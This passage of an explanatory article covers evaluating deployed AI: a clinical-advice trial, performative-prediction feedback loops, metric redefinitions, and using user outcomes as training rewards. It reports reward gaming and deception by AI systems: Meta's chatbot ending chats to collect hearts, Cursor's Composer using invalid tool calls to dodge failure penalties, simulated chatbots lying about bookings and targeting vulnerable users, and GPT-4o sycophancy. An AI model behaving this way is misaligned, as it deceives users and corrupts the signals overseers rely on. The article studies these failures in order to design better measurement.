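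Some control clinicians may also have already learned from the AI. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so any clinician who moved from the earlier study's AI group to the trial's control group had already received up to 11 weeks of alerts. A software error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the AI. Both problems would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

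### No benefit, too few patients or the wrong measure?

Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI assistance, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. This range makes a large harm unlikely but is consistent with a benefit that most clinics would want, so it doesn't support their firm conclusion that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days".

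The trial was too small to show whether the AI reduces failures. Its planners aimed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only advises. If the AI truly lowers the odds of failure by 23%, a trial with this much uncertainty would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. If the clustering factor stayed at 1.5, a trial of that size could detect a fall from 2% to about 1.75%.

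Better care may also barely change a short-term outcome. Based on the 2025 study's figures, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the phone in either group felt better within eight days. Most of those errors evidently didn't stop patients from recovering in that time. If one treatment error in 20 did, preventing errors in 7 visits out of 100 would raise the recovery rate by only about 0.35 percentage points, and a test would need about 50,000 answers per group to detect the difference. Other benefits, such as earlier treatment for high blood pressure, could take years to appear.

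Some outcomes can favour worse care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients felt their needs had been met when they got medicine, whether or not they needed it. They didn't randomise the prescriptions, so the two sets of patients may differ in other ways. Still, a clinic that counted "didn't seek help elsewhere" as success could reward unnecessary antibiotics. Satisfaction scores didn't reflect the better ratings either; the typical score in the trial was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

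The AI may still have had no real benefit, and the trial's other measures give some support to this possibility. The researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. These measures depend less than an overall rating on how well a clinician writes, although several had wide intervals. In an analysis added afterwards, the team found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the AI.

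Clinicians also often didn't follow the advice fully. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, physicians judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them and partly followed another 57%. The trial measured the effect of giving clinicians access to the AI, which may be much smaller than the effect of following good advice.

Together, the two studies give fairly strong evidence that AI Consult improved the records physicians rated, and weaker evidence that it improved the decisions behind them. The effect on patients remains uncertain. A larger trial would help, as would measuring outcomes suited to particular illnesses, such as blood pressure three months after a diagnosis.

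Until then, Penda's decision depends partly on cost. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevents one failure per 1,000 patients, Penda pays about $40 for each failure prevented. Penda could reasonably keep the tool and continue measuring. If the model cost $20 per patient and prevented five failures per 1,000, each would cost $4,000 to prevent, and the same trial would be a poor reason to buy the tool.

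## What happens when the deployed AI changes what counts as success?

Trials like Penda's measure what an AI system does over a few months. A system that stays in use also shapes the cases, habits and records that the company will later use to retrain and judge it. Suppose the rental company adds a model that predicts which refund cases will fail, and staff spend less time on those cases. More of them then fail, and the company trains the next model on those failures.

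A prediction is performative when it influences the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" makes a promise instead of describing one. The paper also warns against equating the idea with Goodhart's law, because a prediction can be performative without anyone manipulating anything. For example, if a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same back road, the road jams and the app's forecast turns out wrong.

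### A loop that ends in perfect accuracy

In this invented example, all refund cases look alike to the model, so it gives each one the same predicted chance of failure, ŷ. When staff help fully, 30% of cases fail. The higher the prediction, the less staff help, and the actual failure rate becomes

y = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ.

The first model learned from cases that staff had helped fully, so it predicts 30%. After each round, the company retrains the model on the latest outcomes.

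| Round | Predicted failure | Actual failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| Eventually | 60% | 60% |

Each retraining halves the predicted failure rate's distance to 60%, where the loop stops because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The prediction then matches the actual failure rate, but twice as many cases fail as would if the model predicted no failures. An audit of the residuals would detect a problem in the first round, when actual failures exceed the prediction by 15 points, but not at the end.

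Economists knew in the 1950s that a prediction can come true after it has changed events. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis shows the prediction, and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the prediction and outcome are equal. The outcome at that point may still be bad.

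*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version, also hypothetical. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients therefore go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't notice that it could now save some such patients.

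### Why retraining can settle on the wrong model

Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 2020. Let θ stand for a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that the company sees after deploying it. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same whichever model the company deploys. A loss ℓ measures how badly a model does on one case z, and the risk is its average:

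Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(φ).

This is how model θ would score on data that arose while model φ was in use. Three definitions follow.

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Performatively stable | θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over θ | No other model would score better on the data this one produces |
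| Performatively optimal | θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ | No other model would score better if each were judged on the data it would itself produce |

Retraining chooses the model that scores best on the data from the last one:

θ_{k+1} minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_k)) over θ.

If the company already has a stable model, retraining returns the same model, so the process stops there. Under certain conditions on the loss, it is sure to arrive as long as the data don't respond too strongly to the model. The distance to the stable point after k rounds is then at most

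(εβ/γ)^k × the starting distance,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the loss's slope responds to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. In the refund loop with squared error, εβ/γ is 0.5, which is why the gap halves each time. If each extra point of predicted failure caused more than one extra point of actual failure, retraining would push the prediction all the way to 100%.

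The loop also shows how far a stable model can be from the best one. Suppose the company scores its predictions by squared error. The average after deployment is

(0.3 + 0.5ŷ)(1 − ŷ)² + (0.7 − 0.5ŷ)ŷ² = 0.30 − 0.10ŷ.

| Prediction | Actual failure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

By this measure, the optimal model predicts that every case will fail, because 80% of cases then do and its confident forecasts have a small error. If the company instead counts each failed case as a loss of 1, the optimal model predicts no failures, and only 30% of cases fail. Retraining does not produce either of these models.

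To see why, split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner do, with φ as the current model:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call the first part learning and the second steering. On data gathered while the model predicted 60%, a prediction of 100% has an error of 0.40, so it looks much worse than the current model. Steering would subtract 0.20 from that error only after deployment. The company also has no reason to predict 0% based on the same data, because 60% of the recorded cases failed and a new model's predictions can't change that.

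Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Current data are enough to check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative model.

Better calibration wouldn't solve this. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a company can always find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, even within groups of similar cases. But he also gives an example where such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected loss on the outcomes the predictions produce.

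### Forecasting and steering

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a simpler problem in which the prediction affects what happens to a case but not which cases arrive. They write the chance of an outcome as

p*(x, ŷ),

where x is what the company knows about the case and ŷ is the prediction or decision. Their example is a school district that predicts which students won't graduate and gives those students extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. The district therefore has to decide whether it wants accurate forecasts or more graduates.

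Kim and Perdomo show that a company can learn enough about p* for either purpose from cases in which it assigned decisions at random. For refunds, the company would compare how similar cases turned out when they were randomly assigned full help or less help.

Random assignment can also reveal whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each case a random prediction of success or failure and comparing the results. If the outcome occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each is about

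N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

at the usual 5% level. For failure rates of 30% and 45%, N is 80. For 30% and 31%, it is about 16,300. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the differences that a given budget can't detect "regions of indistinguishability".

The formula underestimates how many cases are needed. With N cases in each group, the expected difference is right at the threshold of significance, so a test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. The method also assumes that predictions affect all cases alike. If a failure label worsens outcomes for refunds but improves them for cancellations, the two effects could offset each other.

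A company shouldn't randomly label promising cases as hopeless if staff will then neglect them. It could instead hide the model's prediction from staff in a random share of cases, or give extra help to a random share of the cases the model predicted would fail.

### When rising accuracy is bad news

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital treats only those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helps.

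With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result could look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
| All patients alive | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. It rises because withdrawing the treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died.

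A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them lived. Once the hospital retrains the model, it will predict 30% and look well calibrated again.

The opposite mistake is to scrap a model whose predictions look wrong because staff used them to prevent failures. Suppose staff at the rental company give more help when predicted failure is high, so that the actual rate is 60% minus half the prediction. A model trained on earlier cases predicts 60%, staff give more help, and only 30% fail. The model seems to have overestimated failure by 30 points. If the company retrains it on those results, the prediction drops to 30%, staff help less, and failures rise to 45%. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same effect with warnings of septic shock, and suggest recording how often clinicians act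 on a warning. If they nearly always do, accuracy may be falling because the warnings are working.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat all patients alike and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. If the model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to outcomes. The proof doesn't cover more complicated models, but it is a good reason not to treat stable calibration as evidence that a system helps.

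A prediction can also prevent people from checking whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient because of a prediction that he will die, and he would have died anyway, the prediction did no harm in that case, but nobody can find out whether it was right.

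### Customers who give up or learn the password

Deployment can change D(θ) by changing how people behave, which cases reach the AI and the staff, or which definitions the company uses to record the same events. These changes can look identical on a dashboard, but each needs its own check.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, introduced an AI bot on its national phone line, and some callers work around it. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, tells callers with complex problems that they can try to bypass the bot by saying "agent". As more callers learn this, more will skip the bot even when it could have helped them. The bot's success rate could then fall without any change in the bot, or rise if only callers with simple questions stay.

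Other customers leave without telling the company, which may not know afterwards whether it served them. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 17 companies, 3% to 70% of customers who entered a chat queue left this way. A company therefore can't assume silent departures are rare. These customers were waiting for human agents, so the figures don't show how many people give up on an AI.

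For example, an insurer's AI might automatically pay for car repairs that cost less than €1,000. Garages that learn the limit could then split a €1,400 repair into two invoices. The insurer would see more small claims, faster payment and fewer disputes, even though the damage to the cars was the same as before.

### A human baseline that moves

Giving the simple cases to an AI also changes the human results that managers compare it with. The Social Security Administration's bot was handling nearly 41% of calls by July 2025, according to KFF Health News. The calls that still reach staff are probably harder on average, though that figure doesn't show by how much.

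Suppose staff at the rental company solve 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If 600 of 1,000 cases are easy and 400 are hard, staff solve 740. The company then gives 500 of the easy cases to an AI that solves 85% of them.

| | Before the AI | AI's cases | Staff's remaining cases | All cases with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Solved | 740 (74%) | 425 (85%) | 290 (58%) | 715 (71.5%) |

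The AI beats the staff's current rate by 27 points and their old rate by 11, but it does worse on the cases it handles than they would have. The company now solves 25 fewer cases. If managers respond to the 27-point lead by sending the AI more work, the staff's rate will probably fall further and the AI will look even better.

The same distortion can carry over into the next model. Suppose an insurer's staff deny 5% of 800 simple claims and 30% of 200 complex ones, or 10% overall. An AI then takes over 700 of the simple claims. Staff apply the same standards as before, but they now deny 65 of the remaining 300 claims, or 22%, because most of those claims are complex. If the insurer then tunes the AI to match the staff's overall denial rate, the AI will deny far more simple claims than staff did.

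Kim and Perdomo's formula holds the mix of cases fixed, so it doesn't cover this kind of change. D(θ) does, but the company has to break down the results by type of case to see the change.

### Silence becomes a resolution

The company can also change the definition of success. Zendesk added "contained" conversations to its reported resolution rate in 2026, so a client's rate could rise even if no customer got better help.

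The dispute over the SSA's waiting times shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the agency stopped publishing the current wait on its phone line and its processing times for benefits. *How long will you wait for Social Security help?* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) counts 34 real-time measures that disappeared. According to *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (Nextgov, 2025), Frank Bisignano, who runs the agency, told lawmakers that it had changed its waiting-time measures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

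The agency still published its "average speed of answer". Bisignano's critics and supporters both cite an audit of that measure, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). The radio station KFGO gives the main figures:

| | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 15.9 minutes |
| Callers who stayed on the line | 59 minutes |
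| Callers who asked for a callback | 1 hour 51 minutes |

The published average is so low because the agency counts callers who immediately ask for a callback as having waited zero minutes. If everyone either stayed on the line or took a callback, the figures imply that about 27% stayed and that the average wait for help was about 97 minutes. If only 20% stayed on the line, the published average would fall to 11.8 minutes even if no one waited less.

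It's reasonable for the Social Security Administration to separate callback waits from time spent on hold, because people who take a callback can get on with their day. MyChesCo's *From 30 Minutes to 7* reports that the audit found the published data accurate and that hold times fell from roughly 30 minutes early in 2025 to about 7 by September. If those figures also count callbacks as zero wait, more callbacks could explain part of the fall. The administration's own account, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, reports that the agency answered 65% more calls than the year before. More callbacks alone can't easily explain that, although answering a call doesn't necessarily solve the caller's problem.

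The service probably did improve, but the headline figure gave callers a poor idea of how long they would wait for help. The bot was one of several changes at the agency, and these accounts don't show that it caused the change in measures.

The withdrawn processing times are the nearest documented parallel in claims work. An AI system could produce a subtler change. A hypothetical insurer denies 100 of every 1,000 claims, then deploys an AI that asks claimants for extra documents and closes the file as "withdrawn" if they don't reply within 30 days. The insurer now records 60 denials and 40 withdrawals, so its denial rate falls from 10% to 6%, although it pays the same number of claims.

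A billing rule can become the target in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a vendor charges for a resolution when the customer doesn't ask for a person within 72 hours, and trains its agent to produce more billable resolutions. The agent may learn to write "please allow four working days", which could keep customers waiting past the cutoff. Buyers would struggle to detect this from the invoice. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, expects outcome-based pricing to remain a problem until buyers get better at monitoring whether the AI does its job.

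### Isn't changing outcomes the point?

A company deploys an AI system to change outcomes, so a change in outcomes after launch is not suspicious in itself. Perdomo calls the influence of predictions on events "a feature, not a bug", since people predict illness in order to prevent it. Similarly, a support agent that teaches guests to track their own refunds changes their behaviour and leaves staff with harder cases, and both changes may be good for everyone.

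An improvement is real if customers are better off by a measure taken in the same way before and after. To check this, the company can apply the old and new definitions to both periods. Suppose it used to count a case as solved when the customer confirmed it, and now counts any case with no follow-up for 72 hours:

| | Customer confirmed | No follow-up for 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 60% | 75% |
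| After the AI | 62% | 82% |

The company's reports would show success rising from 60% to 82%. But success rose only 2 points under the old definition and 7 under the new one, so at least 15 of the 22 points come from the change of definition.

The old definition isn't necessarily the better one, because many silent customers did get their refunds. Suppose every confirmed case was solved and also passes the new test. The company then needs to know about the silent cases that count as solved only under the new definition, which make up 15% of cases before the AI and 20% after it. It traces a random 100 from each period and finds that 60 of the earlier guests and 40 of the later ones received their money. The estimated share of solved cases is

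before: 60% + 0.60 × 15% = 69%

after: 62% + 0.40 × 20% = 70%.

With only 100 traced cases from each period, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. The company has found no clear improvement, and it has learned that silence is weaker evidence of success than it used to be. Even if the gain were clear, the company would need a comparison group to attribute it to the AI.

### Keeping the yardstick still

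The easiest safeguard is to keep calculating the old measure alongside the new one and publish both. The company should store the raw messages, timestamps and payments, because a vendor that recalculates past results can erase the old series. Keeping the definition fixed won't reveal a change in behaviour, though. A guest who gives up in disgust counts as "no repeat contact" under both definitions.

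Handling a randomly chosen group of cases without the AI can reveal the effects of changed behaviour. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that the original theory of performative prediction compares deployed models only with each other, never with deploying nothing, so it can't define the effect of deployment. In the refund loop, the comparison with no deployment is the important one. If staff never see the prediction for a random group and help those guests fully, 30% of those guests' cases fail, compared with 60% of the others. About 40 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even though an audit of the predictions would find nothing.

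For intensive care, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole units, hospitals or teams. They acknowledge that these trials are slow and expensive, and that the model may be out of date by the time they end. A comparison group also does little to protect against a misleading definition of success if the company applies the same definition to both groups.

Cases decided without the AI are useful for training too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for such cases and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier AI decisions influenced. The weights greatly affect the prediction. If the rental company decides 10% of its cases without the AI and gives them the same weight as the rest, the prediction settles at about 55% instead of 60%. If it trains only on that 10%, the prediction stays at 30%.

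But 45% of the cases handled with the AI still fail, because staff keep cutting back their help when they see a prediction of 30%. Clean data can't fix this response. The company would do better to predict how each case would turn out with full help and with less, then give help where it makes the most difference. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". It works best with data from randomised trials. Without such data, the company needs to have recorded everything that influenced both the help and the outcome.

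The company has to contact customers who fell silent to find out whether their problems were solved, preferably through staff who don't work on the AI. Suppose it phones a random 200 of them, 150 answer, and 30 of those say their problem is unsolved. That is 20% of those who answered, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, depending on the 50 who didn't answer. Calling those 50 again would therefore be more useful than calling 50 new people. The company should repeat the survey after each major change, because customers who learn that the AI can't help may stop complaining.

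The last safeguard is an outcome whose record the AI can't alter, such as confirmation from the guest's bank that her refund arrived.

Outsiders can also take their own measurements. Staff in Senator Warren's office phoned the SSA in June 2025 and waited 102 minutes on average, according to the broadcaster KION, while the agency's website showed an average speed of answer of 18.5 minutes for the year so far. The two figures cover different periods and are based on different definitions of waiting, and test callers may not call at typical times. A company can make its test contacts more typical by spreading them randomly across the week and drawing the questions from real cases. It should hide the schedule and wording from the team that tunes the AI, because otherwise the AI may end up handling the test cases better than other cases.

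## Should outcomes replace reviewers as the reward?

Since outcomes can expose biases that reviewers share, a company might train its AI directly on outcomes instead of reviewers' judgments. If the rental company rewarded replies only when refund problems got solved, a confident promise of a three-day refund would get no reward if the refund took ten days. The company could also train on every conversation, whereas reviewers read only a sample.

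Advertising has some of the best evidence for this approach, because clicks arrive quickly and in large numbers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Advertisers often run several versions of an ad that differ only in their text. The team paired such versions, marked the one that more viewers clicked as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs, much as companies do with reviewers' preferences. Because paired ads had the same picture, title and targeting, the reward model couldn't pick the preferred ad just by learning which products are easy to sell.

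Meta then ran a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Half got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The share of views that led to a click was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but we can't say by how much. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

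Training on clicks beat imitation in the test, but we can't conclude that clicks are a better reward than reviews, because the test didn't include a model trained on reviewers' preferences. Human judgment also still played a part, because an advertiser had to select each text before Facebook could show it.

### Noise and credit

Clicks are themselves a proxy. Advertisers usually care more about purchases, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose 3.1% of views lead to a click and 0.1% to a purchase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7% relative improvement, a company needs about 113,000 views per group if it counts clicks and 3.6 million if it counts purchases. Rarer outcomes also make training harder, because the model learns less from each example.

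It's also hard to tell which step caused the outcome. A refund conversation may contain ten replies and two database lookups but produce only one outcome. If the guest writes again, a reward based on that outcome lowers the score of every step, including the nine correct replies around one false date. These undeserved penalties average out over many conversations, but slowly. If rewording one reply cuts repeat contact from 30% to 27%, the company needs about 3,500 conversations with the new wording and 3,500 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A reviewer with access to the payment ledger could spot the false date in a single reading.

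Delay adds to both problems, so companies are tempted to train on whatever customers do within minutes.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on one such quick signal, the "Love" reaction, which is a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. A heart is an opinion, so it is closer to a review than to evidence of a solved problem, but it comes from the person the reply was meant to help.

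Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's replies. Meta trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to collect hearts, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts.

The team then combined rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (weighted 0.3) and hearts, whose weight varied. Reward models based on annotators' judgments scored helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to one of three variants and collected at least a million prompts for each.

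| Variant | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the 28% gain. The 9.7% gain is less secure, because Meta randomised users but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. A clustering factor of only 1.2 would make it non-significant.

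The aggressive variant had learned to end conversations needlessly. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues report visible gaming only in this variant, but the moderate one also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one example answered a greeting with a farewell.

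The live test counted hearts, the same signal that the reward was built to increase, so it can't show whether users got better help. The paper offers some indirect evidence of wider benefit, which is that new users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But those users may have liked the chatbot more from the start. Even if giving hearts caused people to stay, the aggressive variant's extra 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

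### Cursor's live coding sessions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on behaviour that is closer to the finished work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company updates Composer, its coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and releases the new version if it shows no serious decline on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

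In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and these measures probably overlap with the reward, so the results are encouraging but hard to interpret.

The post is more informative about two ways Composer gamed its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, whereas a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

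Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A support agent could similarly ask a guest for another document whenever a refund looked difficult.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming harder to hide, because they notice when the work isn't done. That is true of missing edits but less true of a security flaw, which can stay in the code for months while the work counts as a success. If someone finds the flaw after 30 days, Cursor may already have released 144 newer versions.

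In code editors, too, some kinds of user behaviour make better rewards than others. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimise for how much accepted code people keep. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions after training, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

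### Learning to influence the customer

Programmers can at least run the code they receive. When customers can't check an answer, an AI system may earn more reward by influencing them than by solving their problem.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with language models playing the users. In one experiment, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. After training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

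In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An overall satisfaction score could hide this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up before and after training, while the rate among the vulnerable 2% rises from 40% to 90%. The overall rate goes from 79.2% to 80.2%, which looks like a small improvement.

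The team then used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm but didn't reliably stop it. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. Adding general safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The team simulated the users and designed their feedback to be exploitable, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often. Williams and colleagues also give a good reason to keep paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But in a conversation with a customer, it can tailor its tricks to that person.

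A related problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

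El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the same effect in competitive settings. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences, then used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and original models.

The size of the increase varied a great deal. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model but fell for the other. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. On 1,024 products, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than the sales result alone.

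### Three ways to combine reviewers and outcomes

A company can use both signals. It can reward outcomes and let reviewers veto bad outputs, reward reviewers' approval and use outcomes to choose between policies, or reward a weighted sum of the two.

The mixture is the easiest to build, but it lets a good enough outcome pay for a lie. Suppose a guest's refund will take ten days, and the company gives equal weight to the reviewer's score and the chance that she won't write again:

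| Reply | Reviewer's score | Chance of no repeat contact | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will take ten days" (true) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| "No refund is due" (false) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The false reply wins unless the company gives the reviewer's score more than about 57% of the weight, and even then a more persuasive lie could win. A veto removes the false reply however well it scores on repeat contact.

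Meta's experiment shows this kind of trade-off. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the classifier sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request. The safety score fell in both variants trained on hearts, even though the safety weight stayed at 0.3. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, so that a low helpfulness score would work more like a veto.

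Vetoes can also fail, as the booking chatbot shows. Reviewers need records that the customer can't see, such as the failed tool call, and they should check the finished policy as well as its training data. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. T-Tech similarly considered serious mistakes as well as automation when choosing its referral agent.

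If a company uses outcomes only to choose among a few trained versions of the AI, and not in every training update, the AI has fewer opportunities to game the outcomes. But reviewers' shared biases still affect the training, and a live test can only pick the best of the versions that training produces.

| Arrangement | Delay | Volume | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as reward, reviewers as veto | Minutes to a few days | Hundreds of thousands of cases or more | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, and reviewers can recognise the serious ones |
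| Reviewers as reward, outcomes to choose policies | Weeks or months | A few thousand cases per policy | Mistakes are costly, as in insurance claims or clinical work |
| Weighted mixture | Minutes to a few days | Hundreds of thousands of cases or more | Both signals measure things the company is willing to trade, such as brevity and warmth |

These volumes are rough guides, because rarer outcomes need more cases. For the rental company, password resets suit the first arrangement, because a login record shows within an hour whether the reply worked. Refund disputes suit the second. A mixture is reasonable for tone, as long as factual errors are subject to a veto.

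The company can also show reviewers what happened next, so that their judgments are better informed. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, this worked even though a language model had made up the consequences. The simulated result of a purchase didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot couldn't improve its reward by exaggerating.

### Duties that outcomes can't outweigh

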